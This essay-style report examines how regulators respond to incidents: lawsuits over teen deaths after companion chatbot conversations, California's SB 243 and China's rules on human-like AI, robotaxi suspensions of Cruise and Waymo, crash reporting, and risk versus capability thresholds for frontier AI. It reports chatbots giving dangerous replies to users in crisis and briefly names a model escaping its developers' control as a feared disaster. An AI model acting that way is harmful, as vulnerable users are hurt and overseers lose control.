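American families had no equivalent authority to turn to, so they sued. Character.AI, founded in 2021, let people talk to companion characters, most of them created by other users. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, though it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with Character.AI characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

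The parties settled, so no court decided how safe the chatbot should have been. The suit still had consequences. More suits followed, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations, a tighter limit than any American law then imposed. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". One weakness of relying on lawsuits to control a product is that a family with a good case may find that the company can't pay.

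Lawsuits against OpenAI picked up in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued over his death. The company introduced parental controls about five weeks later. On 13 and 14 October 2026 alone, it faced 13 new complaints, eight of them from the attorneys general. The group Tech Justice Law (2026) brought one private suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and accuses OpenAI of negligence. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. He counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" in three sessions. If that account is accurate, a filter that searched for words about suicide could have missed much of the conversation.

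These cases could produce quite different standards. The attorneys general want to hold OpenAI to its claims, and a company that had promised less would be harder to find liable that way. A negligence suit depends on whether the company took reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, so OpenAI's defence in Florida matters well beyond that case.

Federal officials have mostly gathered information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders impose no safety requirements. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas could lead to enforcement.

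### California's companion chatbot law

California wrote the same concerns into law with SB 243. New York had acted earlier in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), but California's law is more detailed. It passed the Senate 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026.

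The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not customer service bots. The company must tell people that they are talking to software if a reasonable person would be misled. It must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. It must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

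Some of SB 243's duties apply only when a company knows a user is a minor. The law doesn't require companies to find out, so a company that never asks has fewer duties than one that does. The duty on suicide is to have a protocol, so a company could probably comply even if the protocol sometimes failed, though it might still face a negligence claim.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's earlier rules for generative AI dealt mainly with political content. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft aimed at emotional dependence. The final version, titled "interim" measures, took effect on 15 July 2026 (timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in interim measures*) and is still in force.

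Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes China's rules for services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must identify minors and move them to a restricted mode. All users get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of imminent suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

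A company must also assess its own safety and file a report before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores have to check that it has done so. This is the closest any of the chatbot rules come to prior approval, but the report covers matters such as complaint handling and emergency procedures, and the company doesn't have to reach a minimum score. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, even when someone has been harmed. The power to shut down a service is a much greater threat. Around the time the measures took effect, the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending their AI agent features, Xinhua reported.

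### How long each response took

| Case | Event | Response | Requirement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | No single event; available since 2017 | Order, February 2023; fine, April 2025 | Suspend service; later, better age checks and privacy policy | 5 to 6 years from launch to order |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | Order, 30 March 2023 | Stop processing Italians' data until it meets privacy law | 10 days |
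| Character.AI, California | Death, February 2024; lawsuit, October 2024 | SB 243 in force, January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis protocol, breaks for known minors | 22 months from the death, 14 from the lawsuit |
| ChatGPT, United States | Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | None in law; the company acted itself | About 5 weeks |
| Companion chatbots, FTC | Same death and lawsuit as California | Inquiry, September 2025 | Answer questions | 11 months from the lawsuit |
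| Human-like AI, China | Concern about dependence; no single event | Draft, December 2025; in force, July 2026 | Age identification, ban on virtual partners for minors, safety report | About 6.5 months from draft to force |

The delays are measured from different kinds of events, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Italy could act on ChatGPT in ten days because its regulator, the Garante, already had the power to do so. Pew's survey found Americans as concerned about AI as Italians, yet the United States still has no federal safety requirement for chatbots, so public worry doesn't explain Italy's speed. Chinese officials could issue their measures without a vote in the legislature, and the measures extended a system of filings and assessments that companies already used.

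Public attitudes may better explain whom the rules protect. California and China both imposed their strictest duties to protect children and people in crisis, the users who can least be said to have accepted the risk. Both give hardly any new protection to an adult who relies on a chatbot for tax advice. The lopsided votes in California's legislature fit this pattern, though few politicians would oppose a child safety bill whatever the polls showed.

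### Why no rule states a rate of harm

The three sets of rules rely on much the same tools: age checks, disclosure, crisis referral and limits on design. A company can comply with all of them without knowing how often its chatbot does harm. Some arithmetic shows why a numerical limit on harm is hard to set.

Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and gives a dangerous reply in one of every million. That makes 1,000 dangerous replies a day, or 365,000 a year. No one knows how often such replies would lead to a death. If one in 100 does, the chatbot causes 3,650 deaths a year. If one in 10,000 does, it causes about 37.

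Regulators of other hazards work with numbers this small. If the billion conversations belong to a billion people who each talk to the chatbot once a day, the higher toll of 3,650 deaths a year gives each user a 1 in 274,000 chance of dying from it in a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of that size as tolerable, provided the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. But a minister who adopted that threshold would have to explain to bereaved parents why that many deaths might be tolerable.

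The failure rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in a million, always to someone thinking about suicide. If one conversation in 1,000 is with such a person, the chatbot's failure rate with the people it is most likely to hurt is one in 1,000. That share of conversations is plausible. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

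Unlike robotaxis, chatbots generate plenty of data. By the arithmetic RAND applied to cars, three million conversations without a dangerous reply would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million. This chatbot has that many in under five minutes. Reading them at a minute each would take 25 people about a year. Software would be faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case if one conversation in a million were dangerous. A company of OpenAI's size could afford the 25 people. The harder problems are that readers may disagree about what counts as dangerous and that strangers would be reading millions of private conversations.

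A regulator could avoid much of this by setting a threshold only for crisis conversations and testing chatbots on invented ones. OpenAI already runs such tests, and reported in October 2025 that an updated model had responded as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. California could have set a minimum score on a test like this. The company would know roughly what to expect, so the test would need new wording each time.

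### Whether the measures reduce harm

OpenAI's scores show that a company can improve its chatbot's replies in tests. There is much less evidence that the rules have prevented any injuries, partly because the rules are new, and the best-documented measure has a poor record. More than two years after the Garante's first order, Replika's age check was still deficient in several respects, according to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the EU's board of data protection authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* describes how users could get around the check's cooling-off period by browsing in incognito mode.

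Reminders that a chatbot is not human are of limited use because most users already know. When Sewell Setzer was using Character.AI, it displayed a notice above its chats saying that everything its characters said was made up. A reminder could still help users keep track of time, and it takes almost no effort to add.

In July 2027, companies must begin reporting to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The law limits each report to that count and a description of the company's protocols, so it won't include the number of users or conversations. If referrals double, the state's Office of Suicide Prevention won't be able to tell whether more people were in distress, the software got better at detecting distress, or the company had twice as many customers. Robotaxi crash counts have the same problem when they omit miles driven. The legislature could correct this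 by adding one line to the law requiring companies to report their number of users or conversations. A bill to amend SB 243 was before the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, but it concerned a different section of the law.

China's measures classify people mainly by age. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that this is too crude and that the rules should also take account of mental health. Their criticism is reasonable, because a severely depressed 40-year-old man gets the ordinary product until he shows signs of a crisis, while a contented 17-year-old gets a restricted mode.

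### Privacy, speech and lost benefit

An effective age check requires evidence, such as an identity document or a face scan, and adults have to provide it too. This made the Garante's position awkward, since it punished Luka for mishandling personal data and also told it to find out more about its users. A separate service could check each person's age and tell the chatbot company only whether that person is an adult. The service would still hold sensitive documents, but it would not have access to the conversations.

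Crisis detection intrudes further on privacy, because software has to examine what people write for signs of distress. China's draft told companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but it is hard to see how a company could do both fully. The duty to alert a guardian could also backfire, because a teenager whose trouble is with a parent may stop confiding in an app that can call that parent. California's approach of showing users a helpline number protects more privacy, but a user in crisis may be too distressed to call it.

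The free-speech objection is that governments should not dictate what a program may say or what a person may read. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in the Garcia case declined to hold that it does at that early stage of the case. The objection is weak against most of SB 243, because telling users that they are talking to software restricts very little. It is much stronger against China's measures, in which the article that forbids encouraging suicide also forbids content that violates "socialist core values". Once a state requires companies to police conversations for safety, it can have them use the same systems to police opinion.

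Restrictions also take something away from people who benefit from chatbots. *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that officials should look for ways to support people who turn to AI for comfort, instead of treating misuse only on the surface. In the worked example, the chatbot has a million conversations a day with people thinking about suicide. If it persuaded 1 percent of them to call a helpline, that would be 10,000 people a day, none of whom would appear in a lawsuit, compared with 1,000 who received a dangerous reply.

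That is a good argument against banning chatbots but a poor one against requiring a company to fix the dangerous replies, since the 10,000 would lose nothing. China's measures are meant to keep some of the benefit. They encourage companionship services for old people and still let adults have a virtual partner, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Teenagers lose theirs whether or not it harmed them, and nobody knows how many were better off with one.

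## How incidents and operating experience change the rules

Nobody has a figure for how often chatbots do harm, so lawsuits over the deaths of a few teenagers did more than statistics to shape the rules for them. Regulators of self-driving cars have crash rates, but they also change the rules after individual incidents. In 2023 California took Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, off its roads after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 the state took Waymo off its freeways after incidents that injured nobody.

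### What an accident signals

Paul Slovic explained such reactions by an accident's signal value, meaning how much it seems to reveal about future accidents. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, compares a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory. The wreck may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand railways. The small accident can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the technology.

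That reaction can be sound. Suppose a regulator thinks a new robotaxi fleet has a 90 percent chance of being very safe, with 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it ten times as deadly. The fleet has one death in its first 10 million miles. A flawed fleet would have that record about 19 percent of the time, and a safe one about 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, the chance of a flaw rises from 10 percent to 47 percent. The regulator would learn nothing new about human drivers from one more death among the roughly 40,000 on American roads each year.

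Alarm over a death should fade as the fleet drives more miles. If the fleet had driven a billion miles with two deaths, the chance that it was flawed would still be near zero after a third, because a flawed fleet would have had about 25. But this calculation uses only the death rate. An accident of a kind nobody foresaw is still informative after a billion miles, because every car with the same software may fail the same way.

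In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. More than 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads that year. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018. A fatal Tesla crash in California a few days after Herzberg's death, with the car's driver-assistance system switched on, probably contributed to the rise. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests there, and Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere for about nine months.

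### How alarm spreads

Kasperson and colleagues borrow their main idea from communications engineering, where an amplifier can strengthen or weaken a signal. News of an accident likewise passes through scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and friends, each of whom passes on only some of the information and adds an interpretation. Whether alarm grows depends partly on how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolizes.

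People's reactions then have their own effects, which spread from the victims to the company, the industry and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

In October 2025, a Waymo driverless car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in the Mission District. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for county voters to have a say on driverless cars. The incident mattered almost entirely as a symbol, since human drivers often kill cats without prompting similar calls.

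Waymo's record has also affected trucking. The Teamsters (2026), the union that represents many truck drivers, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to repeal its new rules for testing heavy driverless trucks. The union argued that the dangers of Waymo's robotaxis would be far greater in trucks up to 16 times heavier. Its members' jobs are also at stake, so the suit is poor evidence of what other Californians fear, but it could still delay driverless trucks that don't use Waymo's software.

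Reassurance can increase public concern. Kasperson and colleagues list events with a high signal value, including a regulator's statement that a pollutant carries a very low risk compared with other risks. People may conclude from such a statement that officials don't care about those who will be harmed. A robotaxi company that responds to every crash by citing its average safety record risks the same reaction, even when the figure is right.

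The model describes public reactions better than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it would ever predict which accidents cause an uproar, and they rejected the idea that there is a "true" risk which public reactions distort. That makes it hard to say when a reaction is too strong, but for road injuries, measured rates provide a reasonable standard. By that standard, the ordinary car crash is the clearest example of what they call attenuation, in which people pay too little attention to a large risk. Their own examples include smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt.

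### More miles, more headlines

Growth in use alone can make a safe technology seem to be getting more dangerous. Suppose human drivers cause 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles and robotaxis cause 0.25.

| Robotaxi miles a year | Deaths with robotaxis | Deaths with human drivers over the same miles | Average time between robotaxi deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.25 | 1.25 | 4 years |
| 2 billion | 5 | 25 | about 10 weeks |

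The smaller fleet has a 78 percent chance of getting through a given year without a death, and the larger one has less than a 1 percent chance. A newspaper reader would go from reading about one fatal robotaxi crash every four years to one every ten weeks, although the cars were no more dangerous. The larger fleet also saves 20 lives a year, but nobody can identify the people it saved.

A lack of headlines can also mislead. If a bad software update doubled the smaller fleet's death rate, there would still be a 61 percent chance of no deaths in the following year, and the public would probably notice nothing. A regulator who waits for deaths therefore learns of problems in a small fleet too late and may overreact to deaths in a large one. Injuries, near misses and traffic violations are common enough to show a change sooner.

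### Cruise and the video

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later recalled 950 cars because the software was designed to pull over after a side collision and had wrongly classified this impact as one.

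The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that the DMV did so because of safety concerns and because the company had not disclosed everything about the collision.

The safety reason rested mainly on the dragging. An attentive human driver might also have hit a woman thrown in front of the car, but would be unlikely to keep driving knowing she was underneath. An unforeseen failure like this keeps its signal value however good the average safety record is, because any Cruise car in the same situation might have done the same.

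The other reason concerned what Cruise told officials. The DMV said Cruise first showed it a video without the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another government agency. Cruise disagreed and hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise's summary, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive regulators. Staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at briefings the day after the crash, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it.

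That is a weak defence, because Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of the briefings, according to the programmer Dan Luu's notes on the firm's report. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and assumed that officials would ask questions. By waiting for regulators to notice that a car had dragged a woman along a street, they withheld the most important fact, whatever their intention. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors'.

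It is hard to know how much the dragging and the withheld information each contributed to Cruise's suspension. Earlier in 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on an emergency call, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. That crash involved no dispute about a video, but the injuries were also less severe, so either difference could explain the milder response. The dragging could have justified a suspension by itself. The withheld information better explains why a software fix was not enough to restore the company's standing. A regulator has no independent record of most of what a robotaxi does, so a company that hides one event casts doubt on all the data it has supplied.

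Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days after the suspension to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It later paid about $2.1 million to settle with the state's Public Utilities Commission, federal road safety regulators and federal prosecutors, mostly for failing to report the dragging fully. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business when it abandoned robotaxis in December 2024, so the fines mattered far less than losing permission to operate.

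The California DMV's 2026 *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows immediate suspension of a company's permit either for misrepresenting safety information about its automated driving system or because its cars pose an "imminent hazard". A company could therefore have its permit suspended for misleading officials about a crash even if its car drove perfectly.

### Waymo's freeway ban

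Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped freeway rides nationwide in May, then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen of these incidents. Freeway rides resumed in late July.

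On 5 November 2026 three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

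The ban rested on a finding that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed an imminent hazard, because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. That wording matches the 2026 rules, which let the DMV restrict a permit at once for an imminent hazard but require 30 days' written notice if it finds only an "unreasonable risk". The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold it within 21, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. Neither test depends on how often the cars crash compared with human drivers.

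Waymo's good average therefore didn't show whether its cars recognise a closed lane with workers in it, which was the DMV's concern. Its published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar events on 18 May. A first incursion suggests that the software has a gap, but another one after a recall is far more worrying because it suggests that the company doesn't know how to close that gap.

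MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must now give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. The DMV will decide whether the evidence is good enough, and has set no date. Driverless rides continue on ordinary streets, at more than half a million a week.

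The two California cases suggest that the regulator learned from the first. In 2023 the DMV could suspend a permit, but it could only ask Cruise to cut its fleet. The 2026 rules let it order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or a return to human test drivers. Barring a service from one type of road is more proportionate than closing it, and a regulator that can only close a service may wait too long to act.

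Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where no regulator had ordered it to. It had done the same in May, as Cruise had in 2023. A decision in Sacramento therefore limited deployment in Texas, regardless of how much risk Texans were willing to accept. Waymo may have feared a crash in one state while it was under restriction in another for the same flaw.

Public anger may also have had some influence, because footage of the traffic stop spread widely. But the DMV dated its order only five days after the stop and had the Highway Patrol's own officers as witnesses, so it had little need for the public to report the problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Reimer also told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides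 nationwide after California ban*, that the cars and their software keep changing, so the average may be based on miles driven by cars that differ from those on the road today.

### A pit in Chongqing and a barrier in Anhui

Chinese driverless cars have also had trouble with construction sites. In August 2025 a robotaxi run by Baidu, a search company with one of China's largest driverless services, drove into a deep construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. She was unhurt, and residents helped her climb out with a ladder. Regulators do not seem to have publicly restricted Baidu's service in response.

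A year earlier, in Wuhan, a Baidu robotaxi had hit a pedestrian who, the company said, was crossing against a red light. Many people on Chinese social media sided with the car. This is an example of attenuation, because once people blamed the pedestrian, the accident no longer seemed to be evidence about the software.

Officials responded much more strongly to a crash involving a privately owned car. In March 2025 three students died in Anhui province when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway under repair. The car's driver-assistance system was in control until seconds before the impact. In April China's industry ministry called in carmakers and told them to test such systems thoroughly, explain their limits and stop exaggerating what they could do. That December it approved the country's first two car models that may drive themselves on public roads. They are restricted to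 set routes in Chongqing and Beijing, with speed limits and a driver ready to take over.

China thus tightened its requirements for carmakers and then allowed more automation, within nine months of a fatal crash. The contrast with Chongqing was probably due more to the three deaths than to any special tolerance of robotaxis. Chinese city dwellers' enthusiasm for driverless cars may also have made it easier for officials to continue. But the government influences press coverage, so a muted public reaction is weaker evidence of acceptance in China than it would be in San Francisco.

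### Whether experience makes people more accepting

The research firm J.D. Power found in 2025 that 76 percent of American robotaxi riders had confidence in fully self-driving vehicles, compared with 20 percent of consumers in general. Companies like to present such gaps as proof that riding in a driverless car changes people's minds.

A gap like that can appear even if riding changes nobody's mind. For example, 200 people in a town of 1,000 might trust driverless cars before a service opens. If 80 of them try it, along with 20 people who don't trust the cars, a poll would find that 80 percent of riders trust the cars, compared with 13 percent of everyone else.

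Researchers can avoid this problem by questioning the same people before and after. Zhigang Xu and colleagues reported in 2018 that 300 Chinese students' trust in an automated car rose after they rode in it on a test track. This is better evidence, but the most fearful students are unlikely to volunteer for such a ride, and a test track lacks hazards such as cyclists. A stronger study would randomly select residents of a city where robotaxis are new, give half of them free rides, and ask both halves what crash rate they would accept.

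Unlike passengers, pedestrians and cyclists don't choose to encounter self-driving cars, so their views provide a different check on whether experience changes attitudes. In 2017, after companies began testing in Pittsburgh, the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh surveyed local people. Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues analysed the answers and found that people who had met a self-driving car on the street expected more safety benefits from the technology than those who had not. The encounters may not explain the whole difference, because people who cycle most may meet the most cars and may also differ in other ways.

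National opinion has moved much less. AAA found that 55 percent of American drivers were afraid of riding in a self-driving car in 2022, 68 percent in 2023, 66 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. Most Americans had never seen a robotaxi in any of those years, so the figures mainly reflect news coverage and can't show how living with the cars affects people's attitudes.

San Francisco is the best place to look for an effect of direct experience on public support for robotaxis. GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44 percent of the city's voters supported them in September 2023 and 67 percent in July 2025. The poll sampled voters in general, so the rise can't come merely from keen people choosing to ride. But GrowSF favours robotaxis and so has an interest in the result, and Cruise, the company with the worst reputation, left the city between those dates. If the rise is real, it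 could reflect direct experience, Cruise's departure, or two years without another accident as shocking as Cruise's.

Ridership has also grown. Waymo told CBS News that it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County in late 2025. In September 2026, it provided about 1.5 million across California. Waymo added cars and territory over the same period, so part of the increase came from more people being able to get a ride.

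Even if riding in robotaxis raises acceptance, it may do so whether or not the cars are safe. Waymo has about one injury crash for every 1.5 million miles, or one in 300,000 rides of five miles each. If its cars were ten times as dangerous, the rate would still be only one in 30,000 rides. A passenger who has taken 50 smooth rides could not tell which rate applies. Kasperson and colleagues note that direct experience reassures people about some hazards, such as driving, and alarms them about others, such as tornadoes. Riding in robotaxis, like driving, will nearly always reassure people, which is a reason to give regulators better information than riders have.

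### Permits in stages

Regulators get some of that information by requiring companies to get permission in stages. In California, a self-driving car company tests with a human driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy. When the California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo, it explained that these permits let companies offer their technology commercially, while companies with only a testing permit face limits on what they can charge the public.

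Few companies reach the last stage. According to a California Assembly committee paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six had a permit to test without one. Waymo was the only company running a driverless service under a deployment permit. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half without a driver.

Even after approval, a company must update its safety case and usually test for another 25,000 miles before adding a new area or type of road or raising its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage before they can deploy at all.

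Tests of this length can find common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose a robotaxi meets an active construction closure once in every 10,000 freeway miles and drives into one in 20 of them. It would enter a closure once every 200,000 miles on average, so a 25,000-mile test would have only about a 12 percent chance of revealing the problem. A fleet driving a million freeway miles a month would reveal it about five times a month. Waymo practiced on freeways for years before carrying the public there, and its failures still appeared only once it was in service. Under a staged permit system, someone therefore needs to keep monitoring the vehicles after the final permit is issued.

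### Crash reports

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and gave them one day to report the most serious. Under this order, Cruise filed an initial crash report that did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and it later paid a criminal fine for the omission.

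NHTSA loosened the order in 2025, as part of the Trump administration's plan to cut regulation of self-driving cars. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They no longer have to report automated-driving crashes that cause only minor damage, up to about $1,000, or driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed car.

Dropping crashes that only scrape a bumper is sensible because it makes the data easier to read. IIHS, the insurers' research body, had judged most of the reported crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to tell the police. Four extra days to report a crash matter little for a yearly crash rate but could matter a lot if a flaw is about to hurt someone else. The change for driver assistance loses more information, because a crash that disables a car may have come close to being fatal. The worst gap, which NHTSA left in place, is that companies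 still don't have to report how many miles they drive.

California, by contrast, requires a company that applies to deploy robotaxis to submit its test mileage, its collision reports, and a year's record of hard braking and stuck cars. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the 2026 rules also strengthened the requirements for ongoing reports of hard braking and stuck cars. Hard braking happens much more often than injuries, so it can reveal a bad update within days. But if regulators rely on it too heavily, companies may tune their cars to brake more gently when they ought to brake hard.

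Crash counts alone are too narrow a measure of safety because they miss cars that get stuck and block streets. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights around San Francisco and blocked traffic. Firefighters there had complained for years that robotaxis got in their way. Since July 2026, driverless-car companies in California have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's request. Operating experience led to these specific, testable requirements, and opinion polls played little part.

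### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Operating experience improves a standard only if regulators can see what happened. Cruise is the obvious case where this failed, but companies can also withhold data legally. When Tesla reported crashes involving its new robotaxi service in 2025, it marked the descriptions as confidential business information, and the published records omitted them. Outsiders could count the crashes but not tell whether a car had hit a parked van or a cyclist. Waymo published descriptions of its crashes, which gave journalists more to criticise. Allowing companies to keep these descriptions secret therefore puts more open companies at a disadvantage.

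Aviation encourages candid reporting by limiting the punishment that can follow. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses. NASA does not punish airlines or pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Robotaxi companies could report near misses in confidence to a similar body, but still report anything involving injury to the regulator and the public. A company that had already misled officials would be a poor candidate for this arrangement.

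A long run without accidents can make people careless. The operator in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was supposed to intervene, but was looking at her phone. Federal investigators partly blamed complacency about automation. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Participants in the British workshops on self-driving cars expected to demand less proof once the cars were familiar, and a regulator could easily do the same.

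Overreacting to an accident can also cause harm. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of running a plant. A freeway ban could also lead to injuries, because passengers who want a faster trip may switch to a human driver. If Waymo were as much safer on freeways as it reports being on city streets, some people would suffer injuries that it would have prevented. No published comparison shows whether it is, so for now the DMV has to weigh a known failure without knowing how large the safety benefit is, if there is one.

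The best protection against both errors is to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to lift a restriction. Waymo could show that its cars now recognise closures by driving past many of them with a trained specialist at the wheel. By the arithmetic RAND used for road deaths, about 3,000 encounters without a mistake would give 95 percent confidence that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters. About 300 would show, at the same confidence, that they fail less than once in 100. Road workers might reasonably want the larger number. The conditions the DMV has announced include neither.

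## Whether the same process can work for more capable AI systems

Waymo could show that its cars recognise closed lanes by driving past 3,000 of them. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, will cause the disasters people fear most, such as an engineered epidemic or a model escaping its developers' control. A single failure could kill millions of people. Regulators therefore have hardly any failures to count when they decide how safe such a model must be.

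### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A government might rule that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cybercrime by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. For cars, a limit on deaths per million miles would be a risk threshold, and requiring a special licence for any car that can exceed 100 miles an hour would be a capability threshold.

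Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that risk thresholds are better in principle but capability thresholds are easier to use. A company can measure a model's capabilities in a laboratory, but the risk also depends on how many criminals will use the model and how well their targets defend themselves, which no laboratory can measure. They advise companies to choose a risk threshold, trace how a model could cause harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

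Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that shuts down the country's hospitals. A developer's analysts think 50 criminal groups would try, and that a model with a certain skill would give each group a 1 in 10,000 chance of success in a year. The combined chance is about 0.5 percent, five times the limit, so the developer could release the model only if its safeguards stopped at least four in five attempts. If the analysts had guessed ten groups instead of 50, the model would have met the limit with no safeguards.

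The 0.1 is the only number in this example that the public could sensibly choose. Most people have no view on how well a model should do in a hacking test, but they can say how large a chance of closed hospitals they would accept, and in return for what. If a company has only capability thresholds, its staff have already made that choice for the public, probably without writing it down.

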